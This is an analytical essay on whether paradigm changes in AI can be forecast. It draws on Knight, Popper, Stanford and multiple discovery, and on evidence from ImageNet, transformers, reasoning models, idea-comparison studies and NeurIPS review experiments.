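# Forecasting paradigm change in AI under deep uncertainty

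## What would count as predicting a paradigm change in AI?

A paradigm change in artificial intelligence is a change in the basic method of building or training AI systems, rather than an improvement to the existing method. For decades, much of the field relied on rules that programmers wrote by hand. Today's leading systems rely on deep learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network until its outputs fit a large body of examples. Forecasting paradigm change means trying to predict when the next change will come, what the new method will be, or what it will make possible. These forecasts matter to governments, investors and safety researchers because a regulation or safety technique designed for one method may suit its successor badly. A common sceptical view is that experts' predictions of paradigm change are close to guesswork. To assess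 that view, we first have to settle what a prediction would need to get right and how a guesser's record would look.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty. He used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances. A company that insures ten thousand houses against fire does not know which will burn, but it can estimate from past fires roughly how many will. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can assemble such a group because the situation is "in a high degree unique". The distinction is one of degree, since Knight allowed that even true uncertainties show some regularity once people group them by almost any shared feature. At the extreme, he set apart occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected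 by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment.

Deep uncertainty is a later and broader idea. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study of long-term policy for the research institute RAND, used the term for situations in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of the following: the model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities to put into that model, or the value of the outcomes. For example, two ministers could accept the same odds that AI will do most office work by 2035 and still disagree about whether to welcome it. Lempert and colleagues defined the term to help people make decisions that would hold up reasonably well across many futures when no single forecast deserved trust.

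Policy analysts often grade uncertainty on a scale that goes back to Warren Walker and colleagues. At level 1, the uncertainty is too small to bother measuring, as with tomorrow's mail delivery. At level 2, people can assign probabilities to outcomes, as when a shopper picks a supermarket queue. At level 3, they can list a few plausible futures but cannot attach odds to them; keeping an umbrella in the car is a response to this kind of uncertainty. Level 4 is deep uncertainty, which has two grades. In the milder one, 4a, analysts can still bound the future with many plausible cases, while in 4b they know only that they don't know what the future holds.

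Questions about AI fall at different points on this scale. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Language models largely drafted this RAND report, and staff checked it. Someone asking how much computing power next year's largest training run will use can extend that trend, so they are near level 2. If they ask what will eventually replace today's dominant design, the right answer may not be on their list of possibilities.

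### Three changes of method

The first case comes from image recognition. Starting in 2010, the annual ImageNet contest asked research teams to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could offer five labels per picture, and an error was counted if none was right. The best team in 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%, using visual features that engineers had designed by hand, and the best in 2011 reached 25.8%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network with 60 million adjustable numbers, trained on graphics processors. Its error rate was 16.4%. The runner-up, still using the older approach, had 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner.

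*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the contest's official history, describes 2012 as a turning point and says that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep networks of the same family as the 2012 winner. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error fell to 3.57% in 2015, below a trained human's roughly 5%, and to 2.25% in 2017. Neural networks were not new in 2012, since researchers had worked on them since the 1950s.

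The second case is the transformer, the architecture (the design that determines how information flows through a network) behind most leading language models. Before 2017 the standard tool for language was the recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Each step has to wait for the previous one, so the work is hard to split across many processors. Researchers had already invented attention, which lets a network consult any word in the sentence directly, but they nearly always attached it to a recurrent network. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) used attention without the recurrence. For every word, a transformer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with the keys of the words around it, turns the strength of each match into a weight, and takes the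 weighted sum of the values. During training, all these comparisons can run at once.

On a standard English-to-German test, the new Transformer model scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier system had scored 26.36 and needed more than three times the computation. This was a good result for a translation paper, but readers could not have inferred from a two-point gain that the same design would underlie most of the field's progress for the next nine years.

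The third change was mainly in training, and the architecture stayed largely the same. Developers had been training language models to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then refining them with human ratings. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). Here too, the main technique was decades old. In outline, the model writes many attempts at a mathematics or programming problem, an automatic check identifies those that reach a correct answer, and the training algorithm makes similar reasoning more likely in future. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a comparable model in January 2025, and other leading developers adopted the approach.

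### Where an improvement becomes a new paradigm

The first of these cases is easy to classify, but how to classify the others depends on the unit chosen. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) uses the "model-type", such as neural networks, decision trees or support vector machines. It compares model-types with the paradigms of the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, within which scientists spend most of their time extending an accepted approach, and with the research programmes of Imre Lakatos, whose followers protect a core and adjust everything else when results disappoint. Researchers committed to a model-type similarly tune its settings, and when it fails they may blame a shortage of data or computing power. The analogy is imperfect, as Dotan and Milli point out, because a model-type is not a theory. On this scheme, choices about how a network's layers transform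 their inputs are settings inside deep learning, so the transformer and the reasoning models would both seem to be improvements within it.

Another approach is to measure how much a change improves efficiency. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared 103 transformers with 127 other models and estimated that the transformer cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of seven. All algorithmic improvements together cut it by a factor of roughly 20,000 over nine years. Because these factors multiply, the transformer's share of the progress is log 7 divided by log 20,000, which is about 20%, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. By this measure, the transformer looks more like a large improvement than a paradigm change.

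In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of network themselves at a range of sizes and found a rather different picture. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the leading recurrent design, was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one, and they estimated it at about 77-fold at the computing budgets of 2017. The later refinements they tested gave a combined gain of less than tenfold, which did not appear to grow with scale. They also cite the 2024 study for a 60-fold gain from the transformer, which would roughly double the 20% share.

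Defining a new paradigm as any change whose benefit grows as systems get bigger would be too broad.

In Gundlach and colleagues' accounting, the other change that passed the test was a correction to how developers split a computing budget between model size and data. Few people would call that a paradigm change. The 77-fold figure also rests on experiments with models of fewer than 30 million parameters, which were small even for 2017.

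The reasoning models are even harder to classify. They are transformers, and each begins as an ordinary language model, but developers now train them on a different signal. This is a paradigm change if the definition covers training as well as design, but not if it requires a replacement for neural networks. Depending on the definition, AI had either one paradigm change or three between 2012 and 2024. Forecasters therefore start with a threefold disagreement about the base rate, meaning how often such events have happened in comparable past periods.

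### Which method, when, and how fast

On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions about technology. One of them, reprinted in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, was that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. Large language models took over public discussion of AI in 2023, and the *Los Angeles Times*, in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), counted the prediction as fulfilled. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) accepts credit for the timing but admits to some luck with the date. He had also said that the key paper would already exist by 2018, and the transformer paper did. He did not predict the method, and writes in the scorecard that he "had no idea it would be LLMs".

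A further difficulty is that large language models are a form of deep learning. In the same 2018 list, Brooks predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over, so the natural reading of "beyond" is a successor to deep learning. The prediction has yet to come true on that reading, but on a looser one it came true in the first year Brooks allowed.

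People confuse three different forecasts. The first is which method will win. On the forecasting site Metaculus, will_aldred and elifland posed a question of this kind, asking whether transformers would still hold the best results on most language tests at the start of 2027. When thirteen people had answered, their combined forecast was 72%. The question has a date and a measure, so someone can eventually check the answers. But it covers only whether transformers keep their lead, which is much easier to predict than what will replace them, and the arrival of reasoning models would not affect the answer.

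The second forecast is when a given capability will arrive, whatever method produces it. The wording of the target matters a great deal. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it has measurable effects on society. They observe that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

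The third is how fast measured performance will rise, on a test such as ImageNet or on a measure such as the length of task a system can finish. A forecaster can often extend a trend without any view about methods. But as Sarma and colleagues note, extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. The tests that researchers care about can also change. Dotan and Milli argue that deep learning's success in 2012 moved the field towards tests with plentiful data and computing power, the conditions in which deep learning does best. A forecast about scores on an old test may therefore prove correct after researchers have stopped caring about the test.

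Success at one of these forecasts implies little about the others. A researcher who championed neural networks in the early 1990s was right about the method but could still have been wrong about the date by twenty years. Someone who extrapolated linearly from the first two ImageNet results in 2011 would have expected an error of about 23.4% the next year, which was seven points too high. Someone who in 2014 expected the winning error to drop below the human level within a year or two was right without needing to know which network would do it. A person who believes that current methods will fall short of human-level AI can also expect test scores to rise steeply next year without contradiction.

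### Guesswork as a claim about a record

Experts' predictions are guesswork if, over many predictions, the experts score no better than someone with no relevant knowledge would. That person's score, the guesswork baseline, is one half when choosing between two options and one fifth when choosing among five equally plausible ones.

Counting hits ignores how sure the forecaster was. Calibration takes this into account by comparing stated probabilities with how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated person gives a 70% chance, about 70% occur. This partly answers Knight's worry about unique events. Researchers can't observe many inventions of the transformer, but they can collect many judgments by one person, and Knight himself considered grouping a person's decisions in this way.

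The Brier score combines accuracy and confidence in one number. For each forecast, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the gap, then average over all the forecasts. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. A person who always says 50% is always 0.5 away from the outcome, and so scores 0.25 whatever happens. Now take an expert who always says 90% and turns out to be right 60% of the time:

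0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33

That is worse than always saying 50%, even though the expert's 60% hit rate is better than chance, because the expert was overconfident. In general, someone who always states probability *p* for events that happen with frequency *q* will have an average score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term, here 0.09, is the penalty for poor calibration. The second, here 0.24, is the score the expert would have received by saying 60% each time, slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. With a 60% hit rate, any stated confidence above 70% scores worse than always saying 50%.

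A Brier score of 0.25, which a forecaster gets by always saying 50%, is sometimes too easy to beat. Suppose that a paradigm change arrives in one year out of ten. Someone who knows only this base rate and says "10%" every January will score 0.09. An expert who scores 0.12 on the same question does better than 0.25 but worse than the base-rate forecast.

The small number of forecasts is a harder problem to fix. Distinguishing a 60% hit rate from coin-tossing with ordinary statistical confidence takes roughly two hundred independent forecasts, and paradigm changes in AI provide only a handful. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Most of the usable evidence therefore has to come from related questions about dates and test scores, where there are more outcomes.

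A bad score can also reflect either guesswork or a consistent bias. Suppose one forecaster's last four predicted dates were eight years early, six late, five early and seven late. These errors average zero, so they don't help anyone correct the fifth prediction. If a second forecaster's dates were six, seven, five and six years too early, the errors are about as large, but adding six years to the next prediction will probably bring it close to the right date. The second forecaster's predictions contain real information, and others can correct the bias as long as it persists and they notice it in time. Similarly, someone who is wrong on 70% of yes-or-no questions does worse than a coin flip, but others can do better than chance by predicting the opposite.

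The difference also matters for groups of experts, because averaging their opinions cancels scattered errors but does not reduce a bias they share. Brooks's own predictions were slightly biased too. Brooks recalls that many readers in 2018 thought them pessimistic, but concluded in the scorecard eight years later that they had been a little too optimistic.

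## Is there a reason in principle why breakthroughs cannot be foreseen?

The philosopher Karl Popper believed he could show by logic alone that nobody can predict discoveries. If he was right, there is little point in testing experts on which AI method will come next, because any correct answer would be luck. He made the argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against theories such as Marxism that predict the future from supposed laws of history.

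### Popper's argument

In *Can we predict the future course of history?*, naimisha_forest quotes all five steps of the argument. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history. Rational or scientific methods cannot predict how scientific knowledge will grow. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history. It follows that no scientific theory of historical development can support predictions, and that the historicists' basic aim is misconceived.

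The argument that breakthroughs cannot be foreseen depends almost entirely on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper found this claim convincing in itself, because if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, if someone in 1957 had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, the internet would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

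Popper conceded that this was not yet a proof, and published a fuller version in *The Open Universe* (1982). He concluded that no predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, a machine that worked out today what it would conclude next week would have reached the conclusion today. Popper inferred that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. But this inference treats a society as one predictor, when in practice the people in it make forecasts about each other. An investor who expects one of five laboratories to fix a known fault in its models by next summer is predicting someone else's results, and doesn't need to know how the laboratory will do it.

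Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's key claim is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, then nobody has any of it now. That doesn't establish how much of it there will be, or stop anyone from correctly predicting what people will later accept. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells students they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is a truism, and the students may still get everything right. The article still considers it a good bet that unforeseen discoveries will go on shaping history, because they have done so in the past. This is a better reason for doubt than Popper's, but it rests on experience, and further experience could weaken it.

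Popper also limited his conclusion to historical developments to the extent that new knowledge influences them, and he allowed for conditional predictions of the form "If X takes place, then Y will take place". Astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse unconditionally because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat. AI research is neither isolated nor repetitive. However, some AI progress comes from spending on chips and electricity, and forecasts of that spending depend much less on future discoveries.

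### Inventing the wheel by predicting it

Alasdair MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, made Popper's argument more vivid in *After Virtue* (1981). In his example, someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The first person describes a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it himself. MacIntyre argued that predicting an invention requires saying what it is, which amounts to inventing it.

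MacIntyre applied this to every radically new concept and so to the future of science. He still thought parts of social life were predictable. A university study guide to *After Virtue, 3rd edition* lists the exceptions he allowed, including things people schedule, statistical regularities, and regularities of nature. It also records his warning that people can often explain an innovation afterwards even when they could not have predicted it.

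The wheel is an unusually favourable example because it is so simple that describing one also explains how to make it. Most inventions cannot be built from a description alone. People described flying cars long before anyone could build a practical one, and *Suspense and surprise in the book of technology* (2024), a study of how to predict innovation, uses them as its example of a technology anticipated long before it arrives. Mises Wire similarly points out that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a television set.

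The more detailed a prediction of an invention is, the more of the invention it contains. Suppose someone in 2016 had tried to predict the transformer. "Within five years, computers will translate much better" contains none of the invention. "The new method will process all the words of a sentence at once" states only the goal, but would have been useful to a chip designer. "It will keep attention and drop recurrence" contains the central idea. A forecaster who also specified the queries, keys and values would have invented the transformer. MacIntyre's argument rules out predicting the full design before anyone has invented it, and casts doubt on predicting the central idea, but it doesn't apply to the two vaguer predictions.

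Failing to predict something is also different from being unable even to describe it. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (2026) discusses this distinction, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman and collaborators drew for evolution. In the ordinary case, people know which variables matter but not what values they will take. In the harder case, which Kauffman calls unprestatability, they cannot say in advance which variables a description of the future would need.

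Recent changes of method in AI look more like the ordinary case. Researchers already had neural networks, attention and reinforcement learning, but nobody knew which combination would succeed. *Suspense and surprise in the book of technology* likewise treats prediction as guessing which existing components inventors will connect next, and represents the light bulb as a combination of earlier technologies.

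The analogy with the wheel is weak in another way. Someone who hears a wheel described can see that it will roll, but researchers usually have to train a neural network to find out whether it will beat its rivals. A forecaster can therefore know a design in full detail without knowing that it will succeed.

### Knowing the winner means building it

A more practical argument is that researchers who foresaw a breakthrough would act on it. Suppose that in January a researcher at a large laboratory learns that a certain design will beat the transformer. Building it would bring the laboratory customers and the researcher a reputation, so they start at once. By the summer the design exists and is publicly known to be better, so nobody can earn credit for predicting it. Similarly, traders who know that a share will double next month buy it today, which pushes the price up sooner.

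If this is right, then whenever experts know that one method is better, somebody builds it and the question is settled. The questions that stay open are mostly ones that nobody with the means to act could answer. Experts might therefore know a great deal about AI methods and still score little better than chance when asked which untested design will win.

But a researcher who foresees a breakthrough may not be able to act on it. Someone certain in 1990 that deep networks would win at image recognition lacked the graphics processors and millions of labelled photographs that the 2012 winner relied on. A design's advantage may also be hard to see at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale.

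The wait for enough computing power can last for years. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used for leading models grows four- to sixfold a year. If that continues, a design that needs a thousand times the computing power of today's largest training run will become affordable in roughly four to five years. Someone who understood the design could hold a correct forecast throughout that time, and some researchers did foresee the rise of large-scale learning well before they could demonstrate it.

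Other ideas are affordable but have not been tried at scale. A laboratory with twenty promising ideas and a budget for two large training runs must leave eighteen untested, and the breakthrough may be among them. The staff could have named it as a candidate but could not have predicted that it would succeed.

Experts can have useful information that falls short of knowledge. Suppose twenty designs look equally good to an outsider, who gives each a 5% chance of success. An expert who correctly gives one of them 30% is a far better forecaster. But if success would be worth $300 million, a 30% chance of it is worth only $90 million, which does not justify a $100 million training run, so nobody acts on the expert's forecast.

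Secrecy is another exception. Once a laboratory has privately trained a better system, its staff may be able to predict next year's leading method with some confidence while outsiders are still guessing.

### The option missing from the list

Asking which candidate will win assumes that the winner is among the candidates. The philosopher Kyle Stanford examined the equivalent assumption in science in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often accept a theory after ruling out its rivals, which philosophers call eliminative inference. This works only if the list of rivals was complete. *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"* (Konstantinou, 2022) quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem on this worry: "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?"

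Stanford argues, in Votsis's summary, that scientists throughout history have failed to think of alternatives that were about as well confirmed as the theories of their day. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"* (2025) describes the argument as an induction from all fields and periods of science to the present and future of science.

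Two episodes in astronomy show when a list of possible explanations can be trusted. In the 1840s John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier separately used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unseen planet should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune close to the predicted place. Mercury's orbit also failed to match the calculations, and Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, either a planet or a group of small bodies, but he was wrong. The explanation was Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, published in 1915, which no astronomer of Le Verrier's time could have listed.

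Philosophers disagree about how much follows from cases like Mercury. Samuel Ruhmkorff, in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019), denies that history gives evidence of unconceived rivals in any particular field, although he accepts that defenders of current theories still need evidence that there are none. Chakravartty argues that people who believe only selected parts of a theory may escape Stanford's objection. Similarly, someone in 2016 who could not have foreseen the transformer could still have correctly predicted much of what it would contain. The transformer dropped recurrence but kept attention, and developers still trained it by gradually adjusting the numbers in a network.

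For a forecaster, the remedy is to add a catch-all, the possibility "something nobody has thought of yet". The difficulty is deciding how much probability to give it. Imagine an expert who assumes that the transformer will lose its lead by 2035 and names three possible successors. One is a state-space model, which reads text in order and keeps a compact running summary. Another is a diffusion model, which drafts a whole passage and then refines it repeatedly. The last is a neurosymbolic system, which joins a neural network to explicit logical rules. The expert gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. A colleague points out that this leaves nothing for a design that is not on the list, so the expert scales the three down to make room:

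| Successor | No catch-all | Small catch-all | Large catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-space model | 50% | 45% | 20% |
| Diffusion model | 30% | 27% | 12% |
| Neurosymbolic system | 20% | 18% | 8% |
| Something unnamed | 0% | 10% | 60% |

The expert's evidence consists of test results, costs and technical arguments about the three named designs. It supports the ratio 50:30:20 between them, but that ratio is the same in every column, so the evidence gives no reason to assign the catch-all 10% rather than 60%.

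More test results do not solve the problem. To update on a new result, the expert should multiply each option's probability by the chance of seeing that result if the option is the eventual winner, then rescale the products so they add up to 100%. The expert can estimate that chance for the diffusion model, but for the catch-all would have to say how likely the result is if the winner is a design that nobody has described.

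Suppose the state-space model fails so badly in a large trial that the expert rules it out, and that this failure was equally likely whichever other option wins. With no catch-all for unnamed options, the diffusion model's probability doubles from 30% to 60%. With the small catch-all, the diffusion model rises from 27% to 49% and the catch-all from 10% to 18%. With the large one, the diffusion model reaches only 15% and the catch-all reaches 75%. The trial changes the catch-all's probability, but the expert has to choose the initial value without evidence from the trial.

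Experts risk a poor score if they give the catch-all option too little probability or too much. An expert who left it out has in effect answered 0% to the question "Will the successor be something unnamed?", and will get the worst possible Brier score, 1, if the answer is yes. An expert who said 60% will score 0.36 if the answer is no, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50%.

The starting value has to come from elsewhere, for example from how often experts' earlier lists left out the eventual winner. Ruhmkorff's objection applies here too, since omissions in physics may be weak evidence about omissions in AI. AI's recent past suggests that the eventual winner is more often an available idea that experts overlooked than one they failed to conceive of. A forecaster could therefore list every known but unfashionable idea. That would shrink the catch-all, but the list would contain perhaps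 hundreds of designs, most with a tiny probability, and few decision-makers could use it.

### Several people, one discovery

Adams and Le Verrier reached the same answer independently, and such coincidences are common enough to count as evidence about prediction. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list in 1922 of 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, says they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Five men had claims to the steamboat, and at least six said they had independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

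Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* lists better-known examples, including calculus, natural selection and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted nearly simultaneous patent applications. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton suggested that discoveries in general become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. If each discovery depended on one person's unrepeatable insight, several people would rarely make the same discovery at the same time.

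"Inevitable" is too strong, though, because in a simple model several teams can often make the same discovery even when there is a large chance that nobody makes it. Suppose many teams work separately on a problem, each with a small chance of solving it in a given decade, and let *m* be the average number of teams that would succeed. The chance that none succeeds is *e*^(−*m*), and the chance that exactly one does is *m* × *e*^(−*m*). If *m* is 1, there is a 37% chance of no discovery, a 37% chance of one discoverer and a 26% chance of two or more, so about 42% of the discoveries that occur have several discoverers. For a 95% chance of discovery, *m* has to be about 3, and 84% of discoveries then have several discoverers.

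We cannot tell from the 1922 list which of these cases is closer to the truth, because it does not count the discoveries that only one person made. It also omits problems that many people worked on without success, so it makes success look more certain than it was. The list is biased in the other direction too, because when one team publishes, others stop work, and some duplicate discoveries never happen.

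Another problem is that Ogburn and Thomas had the benefit of hindsight. They could name the railway and the electric motor as the ingredients of the electric railway because the electric railway already existed. An observer in 1920 might have said that the car and the aeroplane made the flying car inevitable. AcaWiki's summary of their paper describes inventions as inevitable once their preconditions exist but "unknowable in advance".

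AI has also had repeated discoveries, but they are only a loose guide to when a breakthrough will come. Paul Werbos described backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a neural network's parameters, in a 1974 thesis. Other researchers arrived at it independently in the mid-1980s, more than ten years later. DeepSeek's reasoning model followed OpenAI's by only four months, but this is weak evidence that the discovery was inevitable, because OpenAI had already shown that such a model was possible.

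Even so, a forecaster can learn something from current conditions without knowing what the discovery will be. In 2016 researchers knew that recurrent networks, which work one step at a time, were slow to train. They had processors that were good at doing many calculations at once, and many teams were working on translation. A forecaster could reasonably have expected that, if this effort continued, someone would find a method better suited to those processors. This is a conditional prediction of the kind Popper allowed. To predict when the discovery would come, the forecaster would also need a base rate for how long such problems usually last, and predicting the winning design would require different evidence.

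The same reasoning helps to predict what would happen if one team dropped out. Suppose ten equally capable teams are working on a problem and *m* is 3. If one stops, *m* falls to 2.7, and the chance that somebody makes the discovery within the decade falls only from 95% to 93%.

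## Can experts tell which new method will win?

Popper's argument allows that experts may recognise a good method once somebody has proposed it. Most of the evidence on whether they can comes from smaller choices: which of two ideas will test better, which papers deserve publication, and whether the leading design will still lead in a few years.

### Picking the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, ran the most direct test. They extracted pairs of competing ideas from leading AI conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. Each pair came from the results of a single paper, so the comparison was unlikely to reflect differences between teams' set-ups. The winner was whichever idea did better on more of the paper's benchmarks (standard tests). They discarded ties and pairs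 with results on fewer than three benchmarks. They then used a language model to describe each idea without its results, and asked people and AI systems to name the winner.

The human judges were 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. They had published an average of 18.6 papers each, and 68% had published on the topic they judged. Five of them judged every pair within a topic, such as reasoning or handling long documents, and spent about nine minutes on each pair. Across 45 pairs, their majority vote was right 22 times, or 48.9%.

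With only 45 pairs, the 48.9% score has a standard error of √(0.489 × 0.511 / 45), or about 7.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 34% to 64%. The score is hard to reconcile with strong expertise, such as a true accuracy of 75%, but a group with a true accuracy of 60% would score this low or lower about one time in twelve.

Wen and colleagues also took the researcher who scored best on each topic, and together these five got 60.0% right. But choosing them by their scores on the same pairs inflates that figure. If five people tossed coins over nine pairs, the luckiest would on average get about 69% right. Researchers' errors overlap more than coin tosses do, so the fair comparison is somewhat lower than 69%, but the 60% is still no evidence that a few of them had real foresight.

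The researchers acting as judges agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues liken to the 75.8% agreement among reviewers at a large conference in 2021. This is only a little above chance. Five people voting by coin toss would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards that majority. The judgment the researchers did share did not help them predict which ideas would work. One common mistake was to favour ideas with complicated mathematics that turned out not to work.

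An AI system did better than the researchers. Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs with known winners and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. The system got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%), seven more than the researchers, but a lead that small could easily be luck. Its 77% accuracy on the full set of 1,585 pairs is more reliable, with a sampling error of only about two points either way.

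Published papers seldom report that their own proposal lost, so the system could have scored well just by learning to spot which idea was the paper's own. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy barely changed when the older idea won. They also tested the system on a small set of unpublished ideas, where no editor or author had filtered the results. It was right 63.6% of the time, which is lower than 77% but still above half.

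*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) describes a larger test, with 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and no human judges. A small model with 8 billion parameters picked the winner 77.1% of the time after training on other pairs, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 without that training. The training and test ideas in the main test came from the same years, so the test measures judgment about ideas more than foresight. Still, both studies suggest that a description of an idea contains usable information about whether the idea will work, although the 25 researchers in the other study didn't extract it in nine minutes a pair.

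### Are large differences easier to see?

Most published ideas are modest improvements on their rivals, and a paradigm change might be much easier to spot. Suppose a researcher estimates the gap between two ideas with a typical error twenty times as large as the gap. The researcher will then pick the better idea about 52% of the time. If the gap is thirty times larger and the error stays the same, accuracy rises to 93%. On this view, a poor score on Wen and colleagues' pairs is weak evidence of how experts would do with something like the transformer.

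The gap may still be small when experts have to choose. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over recurrent networks grew with scale, so someone who compared the two designs on a small machine would have seen only a small advantage. Sasha Rush, a computer scientist, was working on machine translation when the transformer appeared. Rush told Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, that it was clearly useful for translation at once because the scores went up, but doubted that anyone in that position "could have foreseen that it would become so important" elsewhere in machine learning.

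Experts' judgments are also more prone to error when they compare two foundations for the whole field than when they compare two prompting tricks. Besides guessing how the methods work, they have to guess about future chips, the supply of data, and which companies will pay for the large training runs.

A forecaster also has to choose among many candidates, and someone who is moderately good at comparing two designs will often fail to pick the best of many. Suppose an expert judges a knockout tournament of sixteen designs and gets each match right 75% of the time. The best design has to survive four matches, so the expert will name it with probability 0.75⁴, or 32%, compared with 6% for a random pick. With 60% accuracy on each match, the expert's chance falls to 13%.

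Experts' failure to pick the better method when the difference in performance is small does not prove that they would fail when it is large. But most of the large differences that people remember became clear only after the methods were tested. Almost every ImageNet competitor switched to deep networks within a year of the 2012 result, which shows how quickly experts recognise a winner once they have seen the results.

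### Reviewers and the papers they turned down

Conference reviewers have an easier task than Wen and colleagues' judges, because the papers they review include results. They only have to decide whether the work is good enough to publish. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, has twice measured how consistently its reviewers make that decision.

In 2014 the programme chairs of the NeurIPS conference, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. Two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on about 35%, because each accepted only between a fifth and a quarter of its papers. More than half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23%, and each rejected about half of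 the papers that the other accepted.

Cortes and Lawrence later checked how often the 2014 papers had been cited. Among the accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores had no correlation with citations. Among the rejected papers that they could trace to another outlet, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the review process had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The lack of correlation among accepted papers may be partly a statistical effect, because their scores were all fairly high and a correlation is harder to detect within a narrow range. Citations are also a rough measure of importance. But if reviewers could reliably tell which accepted papers would change the field, their scores should have shown at least some correlation with citations.

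Authors greatly overestimated their own papers' chances of acceptance. When the 2021 organisers asked them how likely their papers were to get in, the median answer was 70%, while the actual acceptance rate was about 25%.

Conference committees have rejected papers that later proved important. In 2013 ICLR rejected the first paper on word2vec, a method for representing words as lists of numbers. The conference accepted about 70% of submissions that year, according to Tomas Mikolov, the paper's lead author. Word2vec soon became a standard tool. In 2014 NeurIPS rejected a paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean on distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. Developers now routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their models. In 2024 ICLR rejected Mamba, a state-space model. Nvidia has since built Mamba layers into its Nemotron 3 models.

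People remember these rejections because the papers later succeeded, and forget the thousands of weak papers that reviewers rightly rejected. NeurIPS did accept the papers introducing the deep network that won ImageNet in 2012 and the transformer, but accepting a paper doesn't commit a reviewer to any view about how successful its method will be.

### A wager on the transformer

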